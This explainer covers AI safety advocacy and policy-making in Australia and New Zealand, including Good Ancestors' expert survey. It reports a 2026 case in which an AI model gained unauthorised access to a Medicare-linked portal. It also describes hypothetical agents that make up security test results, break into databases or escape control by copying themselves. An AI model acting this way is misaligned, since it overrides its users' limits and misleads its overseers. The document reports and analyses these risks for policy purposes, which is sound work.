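# AI safety organizations and policy advocacy in Australia and New Zealand

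## How AI policy is made in Australia and New Zealand

A small number of charities, research groups, campaigns and volunteer communities in Australia and New Zealand try to make advanced artificial intelligence safer and to persuade the two governments to act on its risks. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most powerful AI models, so these groups mostly press the governments to test foreign models, set conditions on the firms that sell them, enforce existing law and work with other countries. Ministers, departments and parliaments decide whether any of this happens.

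AI safety means work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, divides the government's part of this work between everyday harms that come with the spread of AI and frontier risks that could bring entirely new kinds of harm, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a page on the website of Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament.

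Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set of frontier models keeps changing. Their generality matters for regulation because a conventional tool performs a specific task, while frontier AI can serve many purposes. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses this difference. Australia's medicines regulator can oversee AI in medical device software because the software has a known purpose. A model that drafts letters, writes code and operates other programs has no obvious regulator.

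An AI safety institute is a body of technical experts that tests AI systems, monitors risks and advises a government on both. A crossbench politician's *AI Policy Whitepaper* describes such institutes as independent advisory bodies and lists Britain, the United States, Singapore and Japan among the countries that have one. The Australian AI Safety Institute (the Institute) is a unit of the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It does not make or enforce rules. Under the plan in the department's *Keep Australians safe*, the Institute studies "upstream" risks, which arise from what a model can do and how its developer trained it. It also shares what it learns about "downstream" harms, which are the effects on people once someone uses the system. Regulators and other departments remain responsible for harms in their own fields.

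### From idea to law in Australia

Australia is a federation, and its federal parliament in Canberra has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Whoever commands a majority in the House governs, currently the Labor Party under Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. Both chambers must pass a bill before it can become law. Governments can also make policy without a bill, and until 2026 they made most Australian AI policy this way. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists voluntary ethics principles from 2019, a voluntary safety standard from 2024 and voluntary guidance on adoption from 2025, all resting on general laws that also apply to AI.

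The Minister for Industry and Innovation, Senator Tim Ayres, and the industry department have usually led on AI. Typically, officials publish a discussion paper, collect responses and advise the minister, who takes a proposal to cabinet. A proposal can fail at any of these stages. *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (Kosterit, 2026) traces one that did. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, or binding duties, for high-risk AI. It received more than 300 responses, and industry warned of lost productivity and innovation. In December 2025 the government decided not to proceed "at this time".

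A minister needs money and staff to set up a new unit inside a department, but not an Act of parliament. Ayres and Charlton announced the Institute on 25 November 2025 and said it would start work early in 2026, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). Albanese announced the Office of AI, a coordinating unit in the Prime Minister's department, on 15 July 2026, and it was established the same day. The mandatory Australian Standards for AI, which he announced in the same speech, take longer. He planned to seek agreement in National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets the leaders of the states and territories, and then bring legislation to parliament early in 2027, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026).

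Other departments are also responsible for parts of AI policy. The Treasury has reviewed how consumer law applies to AI, the Attorney-General's Department handles copyright and privacy, and Home Affairs leads on national security. Charlton has defended this arrangement, saying that the government will pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator", as Kate Chaney reported. An outside group campaigning on one narrow harm may need to convince only one department, but a group seeking rules on frontier models must first find out who is responsible for them.

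Parliament can investigate a subject through a committee of inquiry. One or both chambers pass a resolution that sets the committee's terms of reference (the questions it must examine) and usually a reporting date. The committee then calls for submissions, which are written opinions and proposals. The Australian Senate's *Terms of Reference* (2024) for an inquiry into the adoption of AI invited submissions from individuals and organisations. The committee then holds hearings to question witnesses of its choice, and finally produces a report with recommendations.

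A submission can be a short letter, but organisations tend to write more. In June 2026, Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, lodged 29 pages with a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres. Its *Submission to the Senate Standing Committee on Environment and Communications* (2026) opens with a summary and a list of recommendations, then addresses the inquiry's terms of reference. The first of these concerned the effectiveness of existing regulation, and the group argued that the current framework is voluntary and fragmented and acts only after the fact.

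The pace of inquiries varies widely. According to the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the Senate created the committee on 26 March 2024, the committee asked for submissions by 10 May, and an extension moved its final report from September to 26 November. iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reported that the committee's main recommendation was a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk uses of AI. The government formally responded in April 2026, after ministers had already shelved the guardrails, a decision the committee had hoped to shape.

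The next major inquiry began on 20 August 2026, when both chambers created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Coalition, the main opposition, proposed the committee and the government agreed. Submissions closed on 14 September, 25 days later, whereas the 2024 committee had allowed 45 days. A petitioner on the campaign site GetUp complained that the short window suggested the two major parties had settled the findings in advance. The petition offers no evidence for that beyond the timetable, but a short deadline does favour organisations with paid staff and a submission already drafted over volunteers who write in their spare time.

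A committee can also give advice before its final report. The joint committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October 2026 and recommended, among other things, that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The full report followed in November with more than 40 recommendations. None of them is law, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* pointed out, and the government can accept some, reject others or take no action.

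A government that wants advice quickly can commission its own review. Australia's did so in September 2026, after OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and promised a new AI safety regulator, which will require legislation, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

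Funding requests go through a separate process. Each year, before the government settles the federal budget, the Treasury invites individuals, businesses and community groups to say what the budget should contain. This pre-budget round matters to AI safety groups because much of what they ask for, such as staff and computing power for a testing body, needs funding more than new rules. A submission lets them put a proposal, ideally with a cost attached, to Treasury officials while the budget is still open, though ministers decide what to include.

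The Productivity Commission is the government's independent advisory body on economic policy. Like a parliamentary committee, it holds inquiries, takes submissions and publishes an interim report before the final one, but its members are appointed experts and its staff are largely economists. It cannot make or block rules, so its influence comes from the arguments it gives ministers. White & Case noted that the Commission's August 2025 interim report recommended against mandatory guardrails and in favour of existing technology-neutral laws, which regulate conduct or harm whatever technology is involved. The government shelved the guardrails four months later, but industry had made a similar case in the department's own consultation, so it is hard to tell how much the Commission influenced the decision.

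The crossbench consists of independents and members of smaller parties who belong to neither the government nor the main opposition. A government with a secure majority in the House does not need their votes there. In the Senate, where governments seldom have a majority, a bill that the opposition resists needs crossbench support to pass. Crossbenchers can also question ministers, propose bills and sit on committees. Kate Chaney, the independent member for the Western Australian seat of Curtin, was the only independent on the 2026 joint committee, according to the GetUp petition. Independents have few staff and no party research office, so they have reason to welcome a well-prepared outside group.

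### How New Zealand differs

Making policy takes fewer steps in New Zealand than in Australia. Parliament has one chamber, so no senate can amend or block what the government's majority passes, and there are no states whose consent a prime minister must seek. A governing party is restrained mainly by its coalition partners. Under the mixed-member proportional system, in which voters choose both a party and a local candidate, two or more parties usually have to combine to govern (Xinhua, *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock*, 2026). Their agreement at the start of a three-year term can settle a policy before any department consults the public. In 2023 the National Party's manifesto formed the basis of its agreements with both of its partners (Chapman, *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations*, 2026). Select committees take public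 submissions on most bills, much as in Australia. But New Zealand has only a little over five million people and a smaller public service, so fewer officials can specialise in AI.

Coalition bargaining is under way again in New Zealand. The coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First, which has followed a light-touch approach to AI built on existing law and voluntary guidance, won 65 seats in the 2026 election, one short of a majority (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). Prime Minister Christopher Luxon, who is governing as a caretaker, needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in office. Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, considers a new government unlikely before the new year, so it is not yet clear who will be responsible for the country's AI policy in 2027.

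### Who tries to influence policy

The organisations that try to influence these decisions differ in what they do and whom they speak for.

- A policy charity, such as Good Ancestors in Australia, researches a public problem and argues for a particular government response to it.
- A technical nonprofit, such as the Gradient Institute in Australia, does scientific or engineering work for public benefit.
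- A university group studies AI and often comments on policy as it appears: Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, asked within days whether the AI safety priorities that the ministers Ayres, Leigh and Charlton released in July 2026 made a coherent plan.
- A volunteer community runs meetings, reading groups and courses, and is often where newcomers first meet the subject.
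- A human rights body, such as the Australian Human Rights Commission, is a public agency with a legal duty to protect rights, which leads it to questions of discrimination and privacy.
- A union represents workers, and Australian unions welcomed the Institute as a means of holding developers to the country's laws, according to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*.
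- An industry association speaks for companies, as the Business Council of Australia did when it praised the National AI Plan of December 2025 for its economic promise, a reaction that Kosterit recorded.

### Timeline, November 2023 to November 2026

- November 2023: Australia endorses the Bletchley Declaration at an AI summit in Britain, as an expert comment carried by Medianet (2024) recalled.
- September 2024: The Australian government proposes ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI.
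- November 2024: A Senate committee recommends a dedicated law on high-risk AI.
- August 2025: The Productivity Commission advises against mandatory guardrails.
- 25 November 2025: Ministers announce the Australian AI Safety Institute.
- 2 December 2025: The government releases the National AI Plan and shelves the guardrails.
- June 2026: An OpenAI model breaches a data portal linked to Medicare.
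- 15 July 2026: Albanese announces the Australian Standards for AI and the Office of AI.
- 20 August 2026: Parliament creates the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence.
- 10 November 2026: Albanese promises an AI safety regulator and binding duties for frontier AI companies.
- By 24 November 2026: The joint committee delivers its final report.
- 27 November 2026: New Zealand's final election count leaves the governing coalition one seat short of a majority.

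## Catastrophic risk as a matter for government: Good Ancestors

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, wants governments to plan for disasters caused by advanced AI as they already do for pandemics and terrorist attacks. It makes this case mainly through submissions to inquiries and consultations, and since 2025 it has also published its own research.

### What counts as catastrophic

Australian advocates use "catastrophic risk" for the possibility of mass casualties or the breakdown of essential systems such as electricity and hospitals, but the term has no fixed threshold. In a 2025 survey, Good Ancestors counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in economic loss. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that a later study used a threshold of more than a million deaths, US$100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

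Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk: it covers human extinction and, in most philosophical usage, a collapse from which civilisation could never recover. An engineered epidemic that killed 50,000 Australians would be catastrophic but not existential, and a minister can prepare for one without holding any view about extinction.

Ordinary product harm is much smaller in scale, and existing law already covers much of it. If a business sells faulty software, consumer law gives the buyer a remedy against the seller. That works when the victims are customers and the seller can afford to pay. It would not work for a virus made with a chatbot's help, because most victims would never have used the chatbot and no company could compensate them all. Good Ancestors has also worked on product harm. Its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* summarises its submission to a Treasury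 consultation that began in October 2024. Good Ancestors argued there that AI's capabilities have advanced faster than its safety, in ways that challenge the basic concepts of consumer law.

### The organisation

The charity's advocacy grew out of earlier work by Nathan Ashby, who was funded by ACX Grants, a programme run by the American blog Astral Codex Ten. According to Scene Wiki's *Nathan Ashby*, he tried to amend a disaster funding bill so the money could also go to longer-term risks. In the next grant round, Ashby recommended that a colleague, Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, continue the work, according to the programme's note on the funding site Manifund.

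Sadler, the chief executive, spent 15 years in the Australian public service, where he worked on catastrophic risk, the COVID-19 response, counter-terrorism and the security of computer networks and infrastructure. He has also been a senior political adviser. He has long been active in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. A 2023 biography in EAGxAustralia's *Effective policy in Australia* describes his job as turning the movement's ideas and research into state and federal policy.

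Good Ancestors has a small team. Its funding profile lists three other staff: Nathan Sherburn; Luke Freeman, who used to run the charitable-giving organisation Giving What We Can; and Emily Grundy, a former AI governance researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The American funder Open Philanthropy has recommended grants of US$582,000 to Good Ancestors over two years.

About 80% of the charity's effort goes to AI safety, and much of the rest to pandemics. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth COVID Inquiry* lists its requests to the federal inquiry that began in 2023, including early detection of new pathogens, cleaner indoor air and plans for a pandemic that starts with a laboratory leak or a deliberate release. The charity also helped a coalition of experts, Australians for Pandemic Prevention, write a separate submission. One proposal that concerns both AI safety and pandemics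 is for suppliers of made-to-order DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer had help from an AI model.

### From existential risk to national security

In October 2023 the group, then called Good Ancestors Policy, introduced itself to a state parliamentary inquiry as "dedicated to reducing existential risk and improving the long-term future of humanity". Its *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) has a section on "rogue AI", or autonomous systems that pursue dangerous goals. Three months earlier the group had coordinated an open letter to Ed Husic, then the industry minister. According to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), the letter's first request was that he recognise "the catastrophic and existential risks".

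A year later, in October 2024, Parliament's intelligence and security committee was examining new cyber security bills. In its *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, Good Ancestors asked for the bills' explanatory memorandum to mention "AI crises" alongside emergencies the state already plans for, such as terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires.

Economic arguments became prominent in 2025, when Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton took over the industry portfolio. Good Ancestors told them that Australians distrust AI and so adopt it slowly, and that safety measures would raise both trust and adoption. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* included the charity's warning that inaction could cost billions in lost productivity. By April 2026 the charity described itself as a provider of "evidence-based policy recommendations for Australia's biggest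 challenges". Its *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) concerns compromised AI models inside energy, water and transport systems, and does not use the word "existential".

The audience explains part of this change, since a submission on infrastructure security naturally discusses infrastructure. The security argument was also not new, as the 2023 submission already had a section on biosecurity and counter-terrorism. Good Ancestors kept its older purpose too, and in mid-2025 its home page still invited messages from people interested in "preventing existential risks". The charity's underlying concern seems to have stayed much the same while it learned which parts of that concern officials could act on.

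### The argument and its critics

The charity argues that frontier AI creates severe threats, that no existing regulator is responsible for them, that a country can reduce them even if it builds no frontier models, and that acting early is cheaper than acting late.

The evidence for severe threats mostly concerns misuse. In 2023 Good Ancestors Policy cited an exercise in which students with no scientific training questioned a chatbot for an hour. The chatbot gave them the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, an explanation of how to make them from synthetic DNA and the names of suppliers unlikely to screen orders. The submission mentions no comparison group with only a search engine, so it is unclear how much the chatbot added. By August 2025 the charity could cite AI developers' own reports. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on the national cyber security strategy,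 cites Google's statement that one of its models had reached an "early warning threshold" for helping people to cause mass casualties. It also cites Anthropic's report that criminals had used its Claude model for large-scale extortion.

Officials objected in 2023 that the worst dangers were too remote to plan for. According to the charity, Australia's Chief Scientist called them "difficult to forecast", and a government adviser compared the exercise to the Wright brothers regulating a colony on Mars. In a comment published that year by the science news site Scimex, an expert said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would be hard to improve by making it bigger, and advised a cautious approach to legislation. Models have since improved enormously, so doubts about further progress are no longer a reason to wait.

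A better objection is that a model's dangerous capability leads to an attack only if someone also wants to kill people and has the practical skill to carry out the instructions. The charity answers that terrorism depends on both intent and capability, and that governments already restrict weapons and dangerous chemicals because they cannot reliably identify everyone with the intent. That is a good reason to limit what models will help with, though the argument does not include an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

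The charity's researchers concede in The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), published by a security think tank, that existing regulators, such as those for medicines and aviation, have most AI risks under control. They worry about general-purpose models, which foreign companies train and many Australian businesses build on but cannot inspect or repair. In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release from a campaign that the charity helps to organise, Sadler compared making those businesses responsible for the models' faults to telling Australians to install their own airbags.

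Critics reply that the law already covers the conduct that matters. Hacking, for example, is a crime whether or not the hacker uses AI. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023) said there was probably no need for technology-specific legislation and called for an enforceable federal human rights framework instead. Good Ancestors answers that criminal offences usually require both a prohibited act and a guilty mind, and that when an AI agent carries out tasks with little supervision, the act can occur without the guilty mind. A user might give an agent a lawful task, and the agent might break into a computer to complete it, perhaps without anyone having intended the break-in.

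This is a convincing example of a gap, but it does not prove that Australia needs a new regulator. Parliament could amend the offence, and the government could give the wider problem to an existing agency. The Strategist article itself describes unlikely but catastrophic events as a job for the national security community.

The premise that Australia can reduce these risks attracts the most obvious objection. Australia has limited regulatory clout in AI, as the ADM+S Centre, a research centre on automated decision-making, points out, whereas in mining it is a major power. Good Ancestors replies with measures that need no Australian frontier company:

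- Australia already requires permits for imported synthetic DNA, and could make screening by the overseas supplier a condition of the permit.
- Government departments could refuse to buy models whose developers publish no safety documentation.
- The law on critical infrastructure could cover every data centre that trains or runs AI models. In 2025 it covered only those serving government or other critical infrastructure.
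- Australian experts could test foreign models and share the results.

Australia has made a start on testing by contributing to a joint exercise on AI agents led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, with technical help from Australian companies, universities and research bodies, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. A country can also prepare for failures it cannot prevent. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) uses methods from resilience analysis to assess how well a society could cope with AI risks, with Australia as its example.

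These measures do not address every threat. Australian law cannot recall a model that people around the world have downloaded, or stop a company from losing control of a system in a California laboratory. To reduce the second risk, the charity relies heavily on diplomacy. The Strategist article urges Australia to press the United States and China to be cautious, as it did over nuclear weapons, but does not explain why either country would listen. Even a sympathetic grantmaker on Manifund, considering a grant for such work, thought Australian policy advocacy was perhaps more speculative than direct research.

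The case for acting early faces a problem that the English scholar David Collingridge described almost 50 years ago. When a technology is new, rules are easy to change but nobody knows which ones it needs, and by the time the need is clear, change is slow and expensive. The ADM+S Centre uses this dilemma to explain why governments differ over AI. The dilemma is a reason not to wait, but also a reason to doubt that early rules will be the right ones.

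Good Ancestors tries to avoid the dilemma with rules that can change. It would let a regulator or minister make international standards binding as they mature, and it would start incident reporting as a small voluntary scheme. It also had doubts about the mandatory guardrails of 2024. Its *Mandatory Guardrails* supports duties on frontier developers but warns that a single set of rules for every model, developer and business would over-regulate some, under-regulate others, or both.

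The charity has not estimated the costs of early and late regulation, so its claim that early regulation is "cheaper" remains a judgement. Its main economic figure is an estimate from the Tech Council of Australia and Microsoft that slow adoption of AI would produce 61% less value than fast adoption. Its claim elsewhere of a 2.6-fold gain from higher trust appears to be the same comparison inverted. The estimate does not show whether an AI law would speed up adoption.

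### The AI Legislation Stress Test

The charity's most substantial evidence for its first two premises is the AI Legislation Stress Test, a survey by Sadler, Grundy, Freeman and Sherburn that Good Ancestors released on 19 August 2025. The Productivity Commission had just advised the government to pause the mandatory guardrails until it had completed a gap analysis, which checks existing laws against specific AI harms. Good Ancestors presented the survey as a response to that advice.

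The survey put five threats to 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. Good Ancestors defines the threats as follows and illustrates them with cases from cyber security:

- Unreliable agent actions: an AI agent pursues the intended goal incompetently. For example, it reports that it has tested a system's security when it has made up the results.
- Unauthorised agent actions: an agent competently pursues a goal its user did not intend, or exceeds its authority. Told to do market research, it breaks into a confidential database.
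- Open-weight misuse: a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and users strip out the safety features.
- Access to dangerous capabilities: a model gives people specialist help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or other weapons.
- Loss of control: a system escapes human control, for instance by copying itself or by repeatedly improving its own abilities.

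The authors adapted the method of Britain's National Risk Assessment, which rates very different hazards on common scales of likelihood and impact. For each threat, each expert rated the adequacy of current government measures, the likelihood of at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and the severity of the harm if it occurred. Moderate harm began at about nine deaths or A$20 million in losses, significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million, severe harm at 201 deaths or A$2 billion, and catastrophic harm above 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. The authors published their scenarios so that regulators and security agencies could repeat the exercise.

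| Threat | Current measures inadequate | At least moderate harm likely (55% or more) within five years | Significant or worse harm if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

*Share of experts giving each answer.*

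The threats the experts thought most likely were generally not the ones they thought most destructive. Most expected unreliable agents to cause moderate harm within five years, while few expected a loss of control. But 54% thought a loss of control would be catastrophic if it happened, compared with 42% for access to dangerous capabilities, 17% for open-weight misuse and 9% for unauthorised agent actions. The experts chose access to dangerous capabilities as the threat government should deal with first, because it combined a moderate likelihood with very high stakes.

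The Strategist reported that access to dangerous capabilities was 40–50% likely to occur within five years and would then cause 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in damage. The likelihood question covered any harm above A$20 million, a threshold that one expensive cyberattack could pass, so the figures do not imply nearly even odds of hundreds of deaths. The chance of a disaster on that scale could be far lower, and the survey did not measure it. The article's comparison of losing control of AI with a pandemic, in both likelihood and consequence, is similarly weak because it uses this panel's ratings for Australia and the British government's ratings for Britain.

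Good Ancestors also recruited the panel while campaigning for an AI law. People who already worry about AI are more likely to accept such an invitation, so the 93% figure applies to this panel, not to all experts. Some contributors were close to the charity. Alexander Saeri, an MIT researcher quoted in the press release, had been one of two contacts for its 2023 submission drive. The authors also chose threats that cut across sectors, so the experts were likely to find no sector regulator in charge of them.

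The survey still shows that most of the dozens of informed people who were given precise descriptions of five threats did not think government measures were adequate. Anyone who believes existing law is enough could support that view by naming the law and agency that would deal with each scenario. The ratings don't show what is lacking, since "inadequate" could mean a missing law, a weak penalty or a regulator without staff. Small differences between ratings also mean little, because with 64 respondents the gap between 84% and 86% is about one person.

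The breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 closely resembles at least one of the charity's scenarios, in which an agent breaks into a confidential database. The breach supports the prediction that such incidents would occur, but provides little evidence about whether they will become catastrophic.

A larger study avoids some of the survey's problems. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on more than 270 international experts, including professors, national policymakers, risk managers at large companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. MIT FutureTech explains that the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each of 24 risks, which gives a direct estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The University of Queensland reported that, if nobody takes further action, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five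 years above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical mitigations, five risks remained above 10%. The study is not fully independent confirmation, because these experts also work on AI risk and Saeri belongs to the MIT group involved, but it does show that serious concern extends well beyond one charity's contacts.

### The white paper for 2025–2028

Good Ancestors set out its programme for the parliamentary term in a white paper. Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* made six recommendations for 2025:

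- Launch an Australian AI Safety Institute to assess risks, develop tools and help partners in the region.
- Recruit leading Australian AI experts who work overseas to the government's expert panel.
- Pass an Australian AI Act that can define high-risk systems flexibly and that concentrates on transparency and accountability.
- Add specific guidance on advanced systems to the voluntary AI safety standard.
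- Bid to host an international AI summit and return its agenda to safety.
- Invest in computing infrastructure, using Australia's advantages in clean energy.

*Horizon 2* describes the proposed Act in more detail. Besides allowing international standards to be made binding, the Act would require leading developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage risk, and a scorecard of each model's capabilities and hazards. Open-weight models would need stronger safeguards than closed ones, because a developer cannot patch or withdraw them after release.

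The white paper's proposals for 2026 and beyond are far more ambitious. They anticipate artificial superintelligence and ask the government to consider tax and welfare in an economy that depends on AI. The white paper also proposes a global treaty to cap the capabilities of AI systems, share their benefits and keep AI companies from growing more powerful than countries. Unlike the six recommendations for 2025, the treaty would make sense only to someone who thinks superintelligence is possible, and it is the clearest sign that the concerns of 2023 still guide the charity's long-term plans.

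## Present harms or catastrophic risk: the dispute over priorities

Most Australian groups that campaign on AI focus on people AI systems have already harmed, and some worry that talk of catastrophe draws ministers' attention away from those people. Since 2023, Good Ancestors and its allies have worried instead that ministers would deal with familiar problems and neglect the worst ones.

Present harms are harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, deepfake abuse, scams, loss of privacy and unfair automated decisions. *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the Australian Senate committee's 2024 report, cites software that predicts reoffending and disproportionately targets minorities, and recruitment algorithms that favour men. Disability researchers told the committee that systems designed around statistical norms work poorly for people who fall outside those norms,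 which matters if an agency uses such a system to decide who receives disability support. Automation can do great damage even without advanced AI. In the Robodebt scheme, the federal government used a crude automated calculation to demand money that many welfare recipients did not owe.

### Where the line blurs

iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that the intruder in the Medicare breach was an AI agent, which made the breach a privacy problem caused by a safety problem. A privacy regulator would ask which records the agent could reach and who should have protected them. A safety researcher would ask why the agent exceeded its authority, because the same fault could do far more damage in an agent connected to a power grid.

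Scams differ from a catastrophe mainly in scale. The consumer organisation CHOICE warns in *Sign the petition for safe, fair and accountable AI* that criminals already use deepfake videos, cloned voices and AI-generated websites. According to Minderoo Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, Australians lost more than A$23 million to scam calls in one quarter of 2024, though the figure does not separate AI calls from others. This loss is just above the threshold for moderate harm in Good Ancestors' survey and about a thousandth of its threshold for catastrophe. A model that let one gang hold millions of convincing conversations at once would raise losses towards the catastrophe threshold without changing the kind of harm.

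The Senate committee's chapter lists deepfakes that damage democracy among the problematic uses of AI, and "persuasive disinformation at scale" among the dangers of frontier models. Disinformation can be both a present harm and a catastrophic one, because "present" describes when a harm happens and "catastrophic" describes how large it is. The two camps disagree about which problems should come first when money and parliamentary time are short.

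### Who campaigns on present harms

The Australian Human Rights Commission was asking for an AI law before Good Ancestors published its white paper. Brookes reported in *AI Act needed to protect human rights* that the Commission wanted the government to check its "patchwork" of existing rules, pass an AI Act to fill the gaps and create a dedicated regulator. The Commission has also long wanted a federal Human Rights Act, which Australia lacks. Biometric Update's *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias* links that proposal to the danger of biased algorithms in public decisions.

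Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay has adapted the case to a government preoccupied with productivity. Finlay (2025) argued that building rights into AI law is good business because innovation depends on trust. A day after the Prime Minister announced the Australian Standards for AI, Finlay wrote in *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia's AI Future* (2026) that AI is about people as well as national competitiveness.

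Two digital rights groups distrust voluntary rules. In *The Fight for Digital Rights in the Age of AI*, written for the charity Digital Rights Watch, Gledhill-Tucker (2025) said the technology industry has shown "blatant disinterest in following laws and policies". Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2026), submitted in June, makes ten recommendations, including an AI safety law, a Human Rights Act, stronger privacy law, protection for workers and a pause on new government deals with global AI companies until binding rules are in force.

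The unions are mainly concerned about jobs and working conditions. The Australian Council of Trade Unions' press release *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* calls for legislated protections and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, which the national union body has sought since 2024. The unions want both in place before companies train frontier models in Australia. The press release also cites the Medicare breach and the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as it speeds up its use of AI.

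University researchers supply much of the legal detail. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), co-directed by former Human Rights Commissioner Ed Santow and Nick Davis, helped develop Australia's voluntary AI safety standard and advises company directors on governing AI. In an interview with the Minderoo Foundation, Santow and Davis discussed where existing law falls short and what governments can do now. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney who works with the ADM+S Centre, wants a digital duty of care, which would oblige online services to prevent foreseeable harm. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), she also calls for measures to include people who lack access to digital services, and questions whether the Institute has enough money.

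### The SafeAI campaign

The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation founded by the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, launched the SafeAI campaign in late 2025 to promote AI rules that protect people and still allow innovation. Minderoo's *8 things to know about artificial intelligence* describes the campaign's work as opinion surveys, podcast episodes and meetings between experts and politicians. Calabrese's *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* reports that job losses, privacy breaches and criminal misuse are the public's top worries in the campaign's polling.

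On 14 May 2026 SafeAI brought experts to Parliament House to meet the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, as well as Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton. Seven priorities emerged, according to Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report*. Four of them respond to the public's immediate concerns:

- a digital duty of care, with a right for people to sue large platforms that breach it
- further privacy reform, including protection against decisions made solely by machines
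- more resources for the Institute
- clear rules on the use of creative work to train models.

The other three are a strategy for data centres and computing power, a national capacity to test AI systems, and Australian leadership on AI governance in the Indo-Pacific. None of the seven mentions extinction, although two Minderoo staff at the meeting had "existential threats" in their job titles.

Minderoo works on those threats through other channels. It supported talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security from 2019, and in 2026 it joined Tsinghua University in Beijing to convene officials and scientists on frontier risks. *Australian anti-tech retreat focused on 'existential threat' posed by AI* (Sinha and Panichi, 2025) draws on documents released under freedom-of-information law to describe a private summit that Forrest funded in August 2024 and that Australia's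 online safety chief attended.

SafeAI's support for the UTS institute's proposals is not fully independent. Minderoo has been the major funder of the institute's corporate governance programme since 2023 and also pays for its work on law reform. Davis facilitated the Parliament House meeting, which Santow attended.

### The case for putting present harms first

Critics of the focus on catastrophe argue that AI is hurting people now, while a global disaster is speculative. Because attention, money and parliamentary time are limited, they say, work on catastrophic risk leaves less for addressing present harms. They also argue that fear of future AI helps the companies that build it, and that dealing with today's harms prepares a country for later ones.

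The critics have strong evidence of present harms. Digital Rights Watch's *The opportunities and impacts for Australia*, which introduces the group's submission to the 2024 Senate inquiry, points to more than a decade of case studies, so that lawmakers need no "far-future hypothetical scenarios". The claim that catastrophe is merely speculative has become harder to defend. In October 2025 five Australian researchers, including Snoswell and Shafiabady, answered the question of whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. One of the three, the ethicist Simon Coghlan, argued that language models have no reliable capacity for logical understanding, and that dwelling on superintelligence could distract from biased decisions, lost jobs and copyright infringement. Models have since become far more capable, which weakens his first argument but not his concern about distraction.

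The five disagreed less than their yes-or-no answers suggest. Aaron Snoswell said no, arguing that the danger lies in how people choose to build and use AI. Seyedali Mirjalili said yes, but was more worried about people using AI for war and surveillance than about machines taking over. Both wanted stronger oversight.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about limited attention. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, they showed some participants warnings of AI catastrophe and then measured their concern about different risks. Participants remained worried about present harms, and the University of Zurich quoted Gilardi's conclusion that public debate should not be "either-or". This is good evidence about what individuals worry about after reading a warning, but it does not cover budgets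 or ministers' time, where one item can more easily displace another.

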